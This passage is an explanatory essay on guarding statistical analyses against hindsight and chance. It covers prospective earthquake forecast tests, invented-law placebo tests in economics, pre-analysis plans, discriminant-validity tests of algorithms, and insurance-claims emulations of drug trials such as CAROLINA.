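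All three p-values are wrong if the earthquakes cluster. Suppose the 15 earthquakes came in five bursts of three, each so brief that it fell entirely inside or entirely outside an alarm. Six successes then means that two of the five bursts fell inside, which gives a p-value of 0.25 instead of 0.051. The 0.051, 0.014 and 0.029 all assume 15 independent earthquakes, when there were only five independent bursts. A forecaster who issues alarms after the first shock of a burst adds a further error, because the alarms then depend on the earthquakes.

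Keeping the real earthquakes and moving the alarms controls for bursts of earthquakes, because every set of alarms is scored against the same bursts. But a forecaster who waits for the first shock before issuing an alarm can still gain an advantage, so the comparison alarms have to follow earthquakes as well.

### The Collaboratory's tests

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group of seismologists, tries to prevent these disputes by settling the rules before the earthquakes happen. Its members agree on the region, the earthquake catalogue to be used as the record of what happened, the format of the forecasts and how to score them. Modellers then submit computer programs, which the Collaboratory runs on its own servers. A program can take in data on new earthquakes as they occur, but nobody adjusts the program to improve its record.

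The forecasts give expected numbers of earthquakes instead of alarms. In the Californian experiment, each program ran at midnight and forecast the next 24 hours for up to 7,682 small cells, divided further by magnitude. This format removes most of the vagueness in the VAN debate. Evaluators don't have to decide whether an earthquake 48 km away counts as a success, because the forecast already includes an expected number for the cell where it struck.

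In *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2025) made public more than 50,000 forecasts covering August 2007 to August 2018. Anyone with a new model can now compare it with forecasts made before the earthquakes. The new model, however, is built after the earthquakes, so its makers may have learned from them.

Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, scored the Californian forecasts against 597 earthquakes of about magnitude 4 or more. They first tested whether each model had forecast roughly the right total number of earthquakes. Only two of 21 models passed the older test, which assumes that the total follows a Poisson distribution, but 20 passed a test that allows for more variation.

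Both tests used the same forecasts and earthquakes. One model forecast 678 earthquakes, and 579 occurred. A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, so if the forecast were right, the total should nearly always fall between about 627 and 729. The forecast therefore clearly fails if earthquakes are independent, but not if they come in sequences, because one more or one fewer large sequence can change the total by a hundred. Bayona and colleagues estimated this wider variation from California's earlier earthquakes.

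The wider test is more realistic but easier to pass. One model overestimated the number of earthquakes by about 44% and still passed, so a pass means only that the model's total was not clearly wrong.

Only one model failed the wider test. Kagan and Jackson, the seismologists who criticised the Parkfield forecast, had developed it, and it predicted far too few earthquakes. A related model of theirs predicted too many, at a rate thousands of times higher than its published description implied. Bayona and colleagues recommend checking the code of both. An ordinary research team would probably have corrected such an error as soon as the forecasts looked odd, but in a prospective test the bad forecasts stay on record and a corrected program has to be tested as a new model.

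Comparisons between models are more demanding. Bayona and colleagues compared daily models with a benchmark model whose forecast never changes and only describes where earthquakes usually happen. Many of the daily models did better than the benchmark, and in the later years the newer ones tended to have the largest advantage. But from July to October 2012, a period that included a swarm of earthquakes near Brawley in southern California, the daily models had no statistically significant advantage.

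The daily models rely mainly on the tendency of earthquakes to follow other earthquakes. On the days when four major sequences began, every available model forecast too few shocks. After the largest earthquake, a magnitude 7.2 in April 2010, the models still forecast too few for the first two days. In the two weeks after most of the other sequences began, more than 80% of the models forecast daily numbers of earthquakes consistent with those observed. Such forecasts are useful to a city that needs to know whether damaged buildings will be shaken again, but they don't show that the models can predict the first shock.

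In Italy, researchers agreed on the data, rules and formats for a ten-year experiment that began in 2010. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* that the best models used more than 100 years of earthquake records and included information on faults. The models' ranking stayed stable over time, which suggests that ten years can be enough to tell better models from worse ones in Italy. No model adequately described how earthquakes cluster in space, though models with fault information came closer.

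Even a stable ranking can depend on how the models are scored. Biondini, Gasperini and Lolli (2026), in *Probabilistic earthquake forecasting in Italy*, compared four models that issue alarms with two that forecast probabilities. They converted the alarms into probabilities using earthquakes from 1990 to 2011, then tested all six models on earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more from 2012 to 2023. The probability models tended to score better on the Collaboratory's tests, while the alarm models generally scored better on measures designed for alarms.

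Li, Zhang and Sornette (2025) found a similar problem within a single kind of score in *Design and Implementation of a ~25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China*. Their test was pseudo-prospective, meaning that they kept the later earthquakes out of the models but already had access to them. Models often estimate the probability of each possible number of earthquakes by running many simulations. When more earthquakes occur than in any of the simulations, the scorer has to decide how much probability the model gave to that number. This decision affected the ranking of the models. Li and colleagues recommend extending the simulated distribution with a power law, which falls slowly enough to leave some probability for very large numbers. If a plan specifies only that the models' likelihoods will be compared, the scorer still has to choose how to assign this probability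 after the earthquakes have happened.

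## Invented law dates as placebo windows in economics

Economists who study the effects of laws work with outcomes that tend to persist from year to year. If wages in Ohio are unusually high this year, they will probably be high next year as well. As in the earthquake tests, chance therefore produces striking results more often than a simple null model implies.

The standard method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in places that passed a law with the change in places that did not. Suppose average weekly earnings rise from $500 to $530 in a state that passed a law, and from $480 to $500 in a state that did not. The increases are $30 and $20, so the method puts the law's effect at $10. This estimate is correct only if, without the law, earnings would have risen by the same amount in both states.

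With many states and years, researchers can make the same comparison using a regression, which also gives a standard error, an estimate of how much the result would vary by chance. In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) checked these standard errors by inventing laws.

### Laws that nobody passed

Bertrand and two colleagues took US survey data from 1979 to 1999 on the weekly earnings of women aged 25 to 50, about 540,000 records from all 50 states. They picked 25 states and a year between 1985 and 1995 at random, then analysed the data as if those states had passed a law that year. They repeated this at least 200 times with new draws. The laws were invented, so about 5% of them should have had a significant "effect" at the 5% level.

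In the individual records, 67.5% of the invented laws appeared to have a statistically significant effect. Part of the excess arises because women in the same state and year share a local economy, so they are not independent observations. Correcting for this still left a rate of 44%. Because the expected rate may not be exactly 5% when the wage data stay fixed, the researchers also drew the 50 states at random with replacement, which gave a rate of 49%. The false effects averaged about 2% of earnings, a size that would not have looked odd in a journal.

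Most of the remaining error comes from correlation over time. A state's deviation from its usual level, after adjusting for national changes, had a correlation of 0.51 with its deviation the year before and 0.33 with its deviation three years before. A law also stays in force once passed. If the 25 chosen states happen to rise above their usual levels around 1990, they stay there for several years, and the regression treats each of those years as independent evidence that the law had an effect.

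The size of the problem is easy to approximate. If each year's deviation has a correlation of r with the last, and the link fades at the same rate over longer gaps, the variance of an average over many years is about

(1 + r) / (1 − r)

times what it would be if the years were independent. With r = 0.8 this is 9, so the true standard error is three times the reported one. An estimate then counts as significant when it is only 1.96/3, or 0.65, true standard errors from zero, which happens by chance about 51% of the time. In simulated data with r = 0.8 and 50 years, Bertrand and colleagues found a rate of 50%.

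Further tests confirmed that correlation over time caused the high false-positive rate. The rate fell to 5% when the invented laws applied in ten random years instead of staying in force. It was also 5% in simulated data with no correlation over time. Shorter series lowered the rate too, to 15% with seven years of data and 5.5% with two.

Of 92 difference-in-differences papers published in six journals between 1990 and 2000, 65 were open to this problem, and only five tried to correct for it. Four of those five modelled each year's error as depending on the errors of earlier years, which helps far too little. The table gives results for the simplest version of that correction and for the alternatives.

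| Method | False positives, 50 states | False positives, 10 states | Real 2% effect found, 50 states | Real 2% effect found, 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for time | 49% | 44% | 66% | 51% |
| Error modelled from the year before | 24% | – | 66% | – |
| Resampling whole states (block bootstrap) | 6.5% | 22.5% | 26% | 25% |
| One shared pattern of correlation, estimated from all states | 5.5% | 10.5% | 24% | 14.5% |
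| Any pattern of correlation within a state (clustering) | 6.3% | 8% | 27% | 12% |
| One average before the law and one after | 5.3% | 5.3% | 16% | 6.5% |

The uncorrected method appears best at finding a real effect only because it so often reports an effect even when there is none. Resampling, estimating a shared pattern and clustering all work fairly well with 50 states and worse with ten. With ten states, averaging the years still keeps false positives near 5%, but it finds a real 2% effect hardly more often than that.

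### Ranking the real estimate among the placebos

Placebo laws can also replace the standard error. In the working paper that preceded their article, Bertrand and colleagues suggested comparing a real law's estimate with the distribution of estimates for placebo laws, which works with any number of states. Comparing earthquake alarms with a matched schedule uses the same idea.

The researcher first lists the placebo windows, before looking at the outcomes. A rule is better than a selection made by hand, for example every state without such a law, each given the real law's date. The researcher then runs the identical analysis on every window, with the same outcome, number of years, controls and exclusions. If the real analysis leaves out a recession year, the placebo analyses have to leave it out too. Finally, the researcher counts how many placebo estimates are at least as large as the real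 one and calculates

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of placebo windows and b is that count. If the real law did nothing and its window is otherwise like the rest, its estimate is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. Suppose one state passes a law and its estimated effect is 3.1%. The other 49 states supply the placebos, and two of them have estimates of 3.1% or more. The p-value is then 3/50, or 0.06. If an effect in either direction would count, the researcher ranks the estimates by size and ignores the sign.

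With B placebo windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.20 with four windows, 0.10 with nine and 0.05 with nineteen. A researcher with nine placebo windows therefore cannot reach the 5% level, even if the real estimate is ten times as large as any placebo estimate. Twenty years of data from one state hold only four non-overlapping five-year windows, so one real window leaves three placebos and a minimum p-value of 0.25. Sliding the placebo window forward a month at a time could produce more than a hundred estimates, but neighbouring ones would share nearly all their data and add very little information.

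The placebo windows also have to be comparable with the real one. In *An Evaluation of Difference-in-Differences Methods Using Placebo Event Studies*, Coglianese and Fang (2026) tested 13 versions of difference-in-differences on more than 134,000 invented events, using state unemployment, payroll employment and house prices. No version was best in every case, and the choice of state affected the spread of the estimates at least as much as the choice of version. Invented events in large, varied states such as Texas and Ohio gave estimates closer to zero than those in Nevada, Alaska or Hawaii. An estimate for a real event in Nevada could therefore look unusual next to placebo estimates from the other 49 states, even if it is within the normal range for placebo estimates from Nevada.

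Coglianese and Fang urge researchers to run placebo tests in their own setting to learn how their methods perform. This is sensible if they choose the method before they see the real estimate. Otherwise, the estimate could influence which of the 13 versions they choose.

### How placebo windows mislead

The ranking assumes that the real law's state and date were chosen at random, but legislators don't choose them that way. If states tend to pass a certain law when employment is already falling, the real estimate may stand out among the placebos even though the law did nothing. The best check is to test for an effect shortly before the law, when whatever led to it was probably already at work. Only three of the 92 papers that Bertrand and colleagues surveyed did this.

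Placebo windows have mattered in the long dispute over whether minimum wages reduce employment. Equitable Growth's *Credible research designs for minimum wage studies* rejects one model because teenage employment was already following different trends in states that later raised their minimum wage. The paper's author helped to develop the preferred model, which has more geographic controls and shows small differences in the years before the increases.

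People may start to react to a law before it takes effect. An employer who learns in January that the minimum wage will rise in July may stop hiring in March. If employment falls that spring, either the comparison is biased or the law has already begun to have an effect, and an economist who chooses between these explanations after seeing the estimate can defend almost any claim. The plan should therefore state when people could first have known about the law and end the placebo windows before that date.

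Placebo windows that overlap the real law, or a similar law elsewhere, may contain a genuine effect. Such effects usually spread out the placebo estimates and make the real estimate look less unusual. Coglianese and Fang suggest leaving out the states where the policy changed.

Researchers can also choose placebo dates after seeing the results, but in this case they hope to find no effect. Dreber, Johannesson and Yang, in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, followed a pre-registered plan to collect placebo tests from 377 papers published between 2009 and 2021. If none of the placebos had a real effect, 5% of the tests should have been significant, and 2.5% should have been significant in the same direction as the main result. The actual rates were 3.1% and 1.3%, so researchers had probably left out some tests with significant results. The real shortfall may be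 larger, because any uncorrected correlation over time would have raised the expected rate above 5%.

The most common mistake may be to treat a placebo test that finds nothing as proof that the design is sound. With the before-and-after averages for ten states, a placebo test finds nothing 94.7% of the time if the design is sound and 93.5% of the time if a hidden bias of 2% distorts every estimate, so finding nothing is almost no evidence against such a bias. A stricter rule would require the placebo's confidence interval to exclude any bias large enough to explain the main result.

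### Testing an algorithm on the wrong outcome

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test that similarly puts the burden of proof on the algorithm. The test checks whether an algorithm predicts the outcome it should better than one it should not. For example, a model for admitting law students should predict success at law school better than it predicts race. The outcome it should not predict works like a placebo window, or like a negative-control outcome in epidemiology.

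The test converts the algorithm's scores into probabilities for each outcome, using separate data reserved for this step. It then calculates a loss for each person and outcome, such as the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. The algorithm passes only if its losses are significantly higher for the forbidden outcome. When there are several permitted outcomes, Coston ranks the losses within each person, shuffles them many times to see what ranks chance would produce, and uses the same p-value formula as for placebo laws. A small sample makes an algorithm less likely to pass, and Coston treats a failure as inconclusive.

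Coston tried this on a simple model that predicts first-year law school grades from an admission test and earlier grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was predicted better than any permitted outcome for 91% of people. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed.

The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data were white. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome, partly to stop such imbalances from distorting the comparison, but the conversion does not remove this one. A model with no information about individuals would give everybody a 93% chance of being white, for a loss of 0.07 on each white person. Its loss on first-year grades, split at the median, would be 0.69. For every white person, its loss would be lower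 on race than on grades, and probably lower than on bar passage too, so this model could also rank race first about 93% of the time.

One measure that is unaffected by how common an outcome is still supports the concern about race. For a randomly chosen white person and non-white person, the model gives the white person the higher score 89% of the time. The corresponding figure for first-year grades is 63%. Shuffling the scores among people and repeating the whole test would show how the outcomes rank when the scores carry no information, which would provide the missing placebo distribution.

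Coston also tested COMPAS, a score used in US courts to predict reoffending, against two forbidden outcomes, being under 25 and being Black. The p-value for race was 0.0255. With two tests, the smaller p-value had to be at most 0.025, so COMPAS narrowly failed. If race had been the only test, the threshold would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed. The list of tests therefore has to be complete before anyone runs the first. Coston asks developers to include any alternative models they might want to try, and warns against adjusting a model until it passes.

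### A minimum-wage study planned before the data came out

Economists usually work with data that already exist, so a dated plan seldom proves that its author had not already looked at the data. David Neumark found a way round this in the 1990s. In *The Employment Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Increases* (2001), he observed that studies of minimum wages by the same authors tended to reach similar conclusions. He did not accuse anyone of manipulation, but thought that researchers, himself included, might make many small decisions that favoured the results they expected.

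A journal invited researchers on both sides of the minimum wage debate to submit designs for review before the data were available, much like a registered report. Neumark accepted, but other prominent participants declined. The federal minimum wage had risen in October 1996, and the Census Bureau told Neumark it would release that month's employment data at the end of May 1997. He submitted his design before then. He revised it in May 1998 after comments from referees, and readers can rely only on his statement that he had not yet downloaded the data.

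The study found no significant effect on teenagers as a whole. Among people aged 16 to 24, it estimated that employment fell by roughly 1.5% for each 10% rise in the minimum wage relative to average wages, but this was not significant either. The plan had predicted stronger effects among young people who were out of school and had at most a high school education. The main estimates for that group showed significant job losses about a year after an increase, though some were significant only at the 10% level and some alternative versions showed no clear effect.

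The plan prevented a search through past data for a favourable model, but it named no primary endpoint. It included two measures of the minimum wage, several age and education groups, and versions with and without extra controls. Neumark also added one analysis that was not in the plan and disclosed it in a footnote. Waiting for new data limited the test, because from 1995 to 1996 the minimum wage rose by the same 50 cents in all but seven of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which left little variation to compare. Neumark admitted that many estimates were too imprecise for firm conclusions.

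Two decades later, Neumark and Yen again worked from a pre-specified plan in *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide* (2021). Nationally, they found some evidence of job losses among teenagers but not among young adults or high school dropouts, which is nearly the reverse of the earlier pattern. Both results could be right because the periods and groups differ, but the earlier finding about less-educated workers now looks less secure.

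### Registration alone and detailed plans

Economists who run experiments can more easily commit to their tests in advance, because they collect the data themselves. Many use the American Economic Association's registry, which asks for basics such as the main outcomes and planned sample size. Uploading a pre-analysis plan, which specifies the tests in detail, is optional.

Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised experiments in 15 economics journals. They counted 83 of the experiments as pre-registered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan. Among results close to the 5% threshold, the share that was just significant was about the same for registered and unregistered experiments. Among registered experiments, this share was about 10 percentage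 points lower for those with a plan. Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that significance multiplied a result's chance of publication by 1.38 for registered experiments with a plan and by 2.09 for those without one.

One likely reason is that registry entries can be very vague. Some listed only "health outcomes", and about a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that were not in the entry. But the evidence that plans help is not strong. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this part of their analysis, and the gap did not appear at the 10% threshold. Experiments with a plan also did no better at the 5% threshold than unregistered experiments. Researchers who write plans may also differ from those who register without one.

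Plans also take a lot of work to write. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, imagines a paper with ten follow-up tables, each of which can come out positive, negative or zero. If every result determines the next question, a complete plan must cover 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible regressions. Some early plans in economics ran to more than 50 pages and still did not cover everything. In a study of scholarships in Kenya, several schools withdrew after lightning struck a school and some local people blamed the charity running the programme. Leaving those schools out was reasonable, but nobody would have specified it in advance.

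Olken considers the more moderate approach of specifying one primary outcome, or very few, and labeling the rest exploratory. He also recommends writing the code while the treatment labels are hidden and assigning fake treatments at random to see how much the estimates vary. These fake treatments apply the invented-law method at the planning stage. He thinks journals should not dismiss exploratory results, because social scientists can rarely afford a second experiment to confirm them.

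Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, argue that filling in the registry's fields is often enough. They worry that researchers may have little time to launch an experiment with a government, and that requiring long plans would be hardest on young researchers with little money. They accept that more detail is useful when subgroups are important, when a funder or partner wants a particular result, or when an outcome such as "community empowerment" could be measured in many ways.

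The findings of Brodeur and colleagues are some evidence against relying on the registry's fields, at least as researchers have filled them in. They compared having a plan document with having none, so their findings do not show that a plan has to be long. One page that fixes the primary outcome, the regression and the placebo windows would prevent most of the choices described here. To cover what happens after the plan is written, Duflo and colleagues suggest a short public report, separate from the paper, that gives the result of every planned analysis and explains which ones became impossible.

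## Predicting a drug trial's result from insurance records

Neumark waited for new employment figures because nobody can be sure what a researcher has already seen in old ones. Medical researchers can instead use old data to predict the result of a randomised trial that is still running, so that they don't know the answer while they decide on the analysis.

Health insurers' claims record which drugs millions of patients collected and which patients later went to hospital. Studying them is quicker and cheaper than running a trial. But in ordinary care, doctors and patients choose the drug, and their reasons for choosing it may also affect the outcome. A trial removes that confound by assigning drugs at random.

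### The CAROLINA prediction

The CAROLINA trial compared linagliptin, a newer drug for type 2 diabetes, with an older one, glimepiride, in 6,033 adults at raised risk of heart disease. The primary endpoint was the time to a first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death (PACE-CME, *DPP-4 inhibitor meets primary endpoint in CV outcome trial*, 2019). The main aim was to show non-inferiority, meaning that linagliptin was not worse than glimepiride by more than a set margin.

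Patorno, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2019), in *Using Real-World Data to Predict Findings of an Ongoing Phase IV Cardiovascular …*, studied the same question using three US claims databases. They adapted the trial's entry criteria and endpoint to insurance records, and registered the protocol before examining the cardiovascular outcome. Using data from 48,262 patients, they predicted a hazard ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.05), where a ratio below 1 means a lower rate of events on linagliptin. They therefore expected linagliptin to be non-inferior, without a clear advantage.

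In the trial, 356 of 3,023 patients on linagliptin and 362 of 3,010 on glimepiride had an event, according to the *Portuguese-Brazilian evidence-based guideline on the management of hyperglycemia in type 2 diabetes*. The hazard ratio was 0.98, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.14. Linagliptin was non-inferior to glimepiride but not superior, as predicted.

The prediction could have failed. The team mentioned concerns about the heart safety of glimepiride's class and hints of benefit from linagliptin's in its registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prediction of Findings From the Ongoing CAROLINA Trial Using Healthcare Database Analyses*. Linagliptin could therefore have proved clearly better, and a biased analysis could easily have predicted that it would. However, someone with no data who guessed that the drugs were equal, a ratio of 1.00, would have come closer to the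 trial's result of 0.98 than the team did.

It is harder than it should be to check whether the prediction came before the trial's results. The finding that linagliptin was non-inferior was public by 14 February 2019, and ADA Meeting News' *CAROLINA trial finds no difference in CV risk between linagliptin, glimepiride* dates the full results to 10 June. The prediction appeared online on 25 June, but Wang and Schneeweiss (2023), in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, state that the team produced it before the trial's results were public.

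### Four controls for confounds

People who take a diabetes drug differ from those who take none in how ill they are and how often they see a doctor. Patorno and colleagues avoided this confound by using an active comparator, a second drug that doctors prescribe for the same purpose. Guidelines recommended both drug classes at the same stage, after metformin, the usual first treatment. The comparison can still be confounded by whatever leads a doctor to pick one drug over the other, and money is an obvious candidate. Wealthier patients tend to be healthier and can more easily afford an expensive new drug, but insurance claims contain little information about income.

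Results from three other trials suggest this bias is real. CARMELINA, TECOS and SAVOR-TIMI compared drugs of linagliptin's class with a placebo and found hazard ratios between 0.98 and 1.02. Wang and Schneeweiss emulated these trials using insurance claims, with a much cheaper class of drug instead of the placebo, and got 0.90, 0.89 and 0.81. The predicted 0.91 for CAROLINA fits this pattern, although chance could also explain why it was lower than the trial's 0.98.

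Patorno and colleagues began follow-up at first use, which they defined as collecting either drug after at least 180 days without it. Long-term users are a selected group, because patients whom a drug harmed early have already stopped taking it or died. Starting at first use also avoids crediting a drug with the time patients had to survive before they were prescribed it, but it doesn't control what happens later. Patients in ordinary care tend to stop their drugs sooner than trial participants do, and the insurance claims covered less than four and a half years, compared with a median follow-up of 6.3 years in the trial.

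The third control was matching on propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a patient receives one drug rather than the other:

e(x) = P(linagliptin | x)

where x stands for the patient's recorded characteristics, of which the team used more than 120. A statistical model estimates the score for every patient. The researchers then pair each linagliptin patient with a glimepiride patient who has almost the same score, and leave out anyone without a partner. Two patients who both score 0.3 may differ in age or kidney function, but over thousands of pairs such differences should even out. This deals with confounds in the records. Diet, income and anything else missing from them can still differ between the groups.

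Matching hardly affected the CAROLINA prediction, which would have been 0.92 without it, so the prediction's success is little evidence that matching works. Matching made much more difference for LEADER, a trial of another diabetes drug, where it moved the estimate from 0.57 to 0.82. The trial's result was 0.87.

Finally, the team checked two outcomes whose answers they already knew. Glimepiride causes low blood sugar, and they found a hazard ratio of 2.38 for that outcome for glimepiride against linagliptin. Neither drug should affect end-stage kidney disease much, so that outcome served as a negative control. Its hazard ratio was close to 1, at 1.08, but the interval ran from 0.66 to 1.79, so a bias large enough to produce linagliptin's entire 9% advantage could easily have gone unnoticed. This control also could not detect a confounder that affects hearts but not kidneys.

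Control outcomes have a poor record of identifying emulations that disagree with their trials. Wang and Schneeweiss evaluated 35 control outcomes across their emulations, and 83% gave the expected result. In five of the six emulations with an unexpected control result, the main result agreed strongly with the trial. The emulations of PARADIGM-HF, IMPACT and POET-COPD passed all their control checks but disagreed with the trials on every measure.

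### How one covariate can reverse a result

The choice of covariates, the patient characteristics to match on, can determine the result. Suppose 10,000 patients start a new drug and 10,000 start an old one, which doctors mostly give to patients who already have heart disease.

| Earlier heart disease | New drug: patients | New drug: heart attacks | Old drug: patients | Old drug: heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
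| Yes | 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 4,000 | 800 (20%) |
| No | 9,000 | 540 (6%) | 6,000 | 300 (5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 780 (7.8%) | 10,000 | 1,100 (11%) |

If the researcher matches on earlier heart disease, 1,000 pairs have it and 6,000 don't. In these pairs, 600 patients on the new drug and 500 on the old one have heart attacks, so the new drug appears to raise the risk by 20%. If the researcher doesn't match on earlier heart disease and the groups are otherwise alike, all 10,000 pairs stay in, and the new drug appears to cut the risk by 29%. Both differences are too large to attribute to chance.

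Heart disease obviously belongs in this model, but many real choices are less clear. A researcher might argue for leaving out a covariate because insurers' diagnosis codes are unreliable, and will probably find that argument more convincing after seeing that the covariate spoils a good result. Ten debatable covariates, each included or left out, give 1,024 possible models. Fixing the list before examining the outcome prevents researchers from choosing a model by its result, though the list may still be wrong.

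Adjustment can change the estimate considerably. For HORIZON-PFT, a trial of an osteoporosis drug, the insurance claims gave a hazard ratio of 1.08 before matching and 0.72 after. The trial itself had found a hazard ratio of 0.59.

### Thirty-two emulated trials

The CAROLINA prediction became part of RCT-DUPLICATE, a Harvard programme that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) funded to learn when studies using insurance claims can produce the same results as trials. Wang and Schneeweiss report the programme's emulations of 32 trials. Thirty of those trials had finished, and two, CAROLINA and PRONOUNCE, were still running.

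For each trial, the team adapted the design to insurance data, then checked that there were enough patients and that matching balanced the groups. They registered a full protocol before counting outcomes by drug. The insurance claims did not record causes of death, so the team counted all deaths where a trial had counted cardiovascular deaths. They declared this substitution, so it is not outcome switching.

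The team also fixed three yes-or-no measures of agreement in advance. Significance agreement requires the two estimates and their intervals to fall on the same side of no effect, with partial credit for meeting a trial's non-inferiority criteria. Estimate agreement requires the claims estimate to lie inside the trial's 95% interval. The third measure uses the standardised difference,

z = (θ₁ − θ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

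where θ₁ and θ₂ are the effects in the trial and the claims, usually as logarithms of hazard ratios, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard errors. The two agree if z lies between −1.96 and 1.96. For CAROLINA, z was 0.70. The team also calculated the correlation between the two sets of results.

| Measure | All 32 trials | 16 closely emulated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significance agreement | 75% | 94% | 56% |
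| Estimate agreement | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardised difference agreement | 75% | 88% | 69% |
| Correlation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |

These percentages need to be compared with a null model, such as one that predicts the same ratio for every trial. By a count from the published results, the claims estimate fell inside the trial's interval for 20 of the 31 trials that reported their effect as a ratio. Predicting 1.00 every time, without using the claims data, would have succeeded for 13 trials, and predicting 0.85 would have succeeded for 20. The second comparison is unfair to the programme because 0.85 was chosen after looking at the trial results, but it shows that estimate agreement is an easy test to pass when most effects are modest and most intervals are wide.

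The correlation is a better measure here because a constant forecast doesn't distinguish large effects from small ones. But it depends heavily on RECORD1, a trial of blood thinners after hip replacement, which had by far the largest effect (0.25 in the trial and 0.17 in the claims). Without RECORD1, the correlation falls from 0.82 to about 0.53. Wang and Schneeweiss acknowledge the problem and report that removing one or two possible outliers gave correlations between 0.44 and 0.86.

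### A grouping made after the results

The most quoted finding is the high agreement among the 16 closely emulated trials. Wang and Schneeweiss label this analysis exploratory, because they devised the grouping after meeting difficulties during the work. To count as close, an emulation had to avoid four problems:

- Treatment began in hospital, where claims do not record drugs.
- The trial admitted mainly patients who had already responded to one of its treatments.
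- Patients had to stop their usual medicine when they joined the trial.
- The drug took a long time to work.

The comparator and outcome also had to be at least moderately well matched, and one of them had to be good.

These are sensible reasons for insurance claims and trials to disagree, but nobody wrote them down in 2017, although somebody could have. People who know which emulations failed can easily find features that the failures share. The team did not include differences in age or dose changes during the trial among these reasons, though they might have seemed equally reasonable. However, the team kept ONTARGET and EINSTEIN-PE in the close group even though both had missed on two of the three measures, so they did not simply sort the trials by result.

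Without RECORD1, the correlation in the close group falls from 0.93 to about 0.68, much nearer the 0.53 in the other group. The close group still does better on the yes-or-no measures, and one trial cannot account for that difference. The grouping is best treated as a promising hypothesis to test in new trials.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026; a different Wang) partly tested this hypothesis in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*. They applied the same criteria to 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. Standardised differences agreed for 87% of the close pairs and 68% of the rest. This supports the hypothesis, though 29 of the pairs came from RCT-DUPLICATE itself, and the reviewers judged closeness after the results had been published.

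### Tuning to a known answer

The team knew the results of 30 of the 32 trials before writing the protocol. In the Harvard Gazette's *Real-world answers for patients up against the clock* (2026), Shirley Wang sums up the critics' objection as "maybe you're tailoring to get those results".

Registration partly addresses this, because the team could not try several analyses and keep the one closest to the trial's result without breaking the protocol. Slides from Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2022) also describe an audit trail that the FDA could see throughout. But people who know a trial's result, and know what results a database tends to produce, can still write a protocol that makes a match more likely.

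If tuning were common, unregistered emulations might agree with their trials better than registered ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues found no link between registration and agreement, but this is weak evidence against tuning because only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol and researchers may have left failed emulations unpublished. Their review also cites Hemkens and colleagues, who looked at 16 comparisons in which the study of routine health data came out before the trial. Those studies' mortality estimates were about 31% more favourable to the treatment than the trials' estimates. Most such studies were not designed to copy a trial, so poor design could explain the gap as well as the researchers' not knowing the trial's result.

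Predicting the results of unfinished trials distinguishes between these explanations, because the design is careful but the result is not yet known. The RCT-DUPLICATE team has now made seven such predictions, which it presented in the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026).

| Trial | Predicted ratio | Trial's result | Prediction inside trial's interval |
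|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84–1.14) | Yes |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59–2.79) | Yes |
| SEPRA | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89–1.51) | Yes |
| SOUL | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77–0.96) | Yes |
| GRADE | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72–0.88) | No |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31–0.63) | No |
| COBRRA-AF | 0.69 | Still running | – |

Four of the six predictions with a result were inside the interval, the same proportion as for the 32 emulations. We therefore have no sign that the team does much worse when it can't see the trial's result, but six trials are too few to reveal a moderate difference.

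Some of the successes are more impressive than others. PRONOUNCE stopped early, and its confidence interval is so wide that almost any prediction would have agreed with it. SOUL, a trial of semaglutide tablets, was a far harder test. The insurance claims gave a hazard ratio of 0.54 before adjustment and 0.85 after, so the team had to remove a very large bias without knowing that the trial would find 0.86.

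The team classes its emulation of GRADE as not close, citing differences in how doctors adjust doses and measure outcomes. This would be a stronger defence if the team had made the classification before the result came out. It rated its emulation of COBRRA-VTE, which compared bleeding on two blood thinners, as close. The insurance claims correctly showed less bleeding on apixaban than on rivaroxaban but understated the difference.

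Whether COBRRA-VTE also fails on the standardised difference depends on which statistic is used. The webinar slides use the trial's odds ratio of 0.44, which gives a z of −2.1 and fails. EMJ's *Study Proves Safety of Apixaban Over Rivaroxaban* reports the same trial as a relative risk of 0.46, and the patient numbers behind that figure give a z of about −1.9, which passes. The prediction was a third statistic, a hazard ratio. A plan should name the trial statistic that will be used to judge the prediction.

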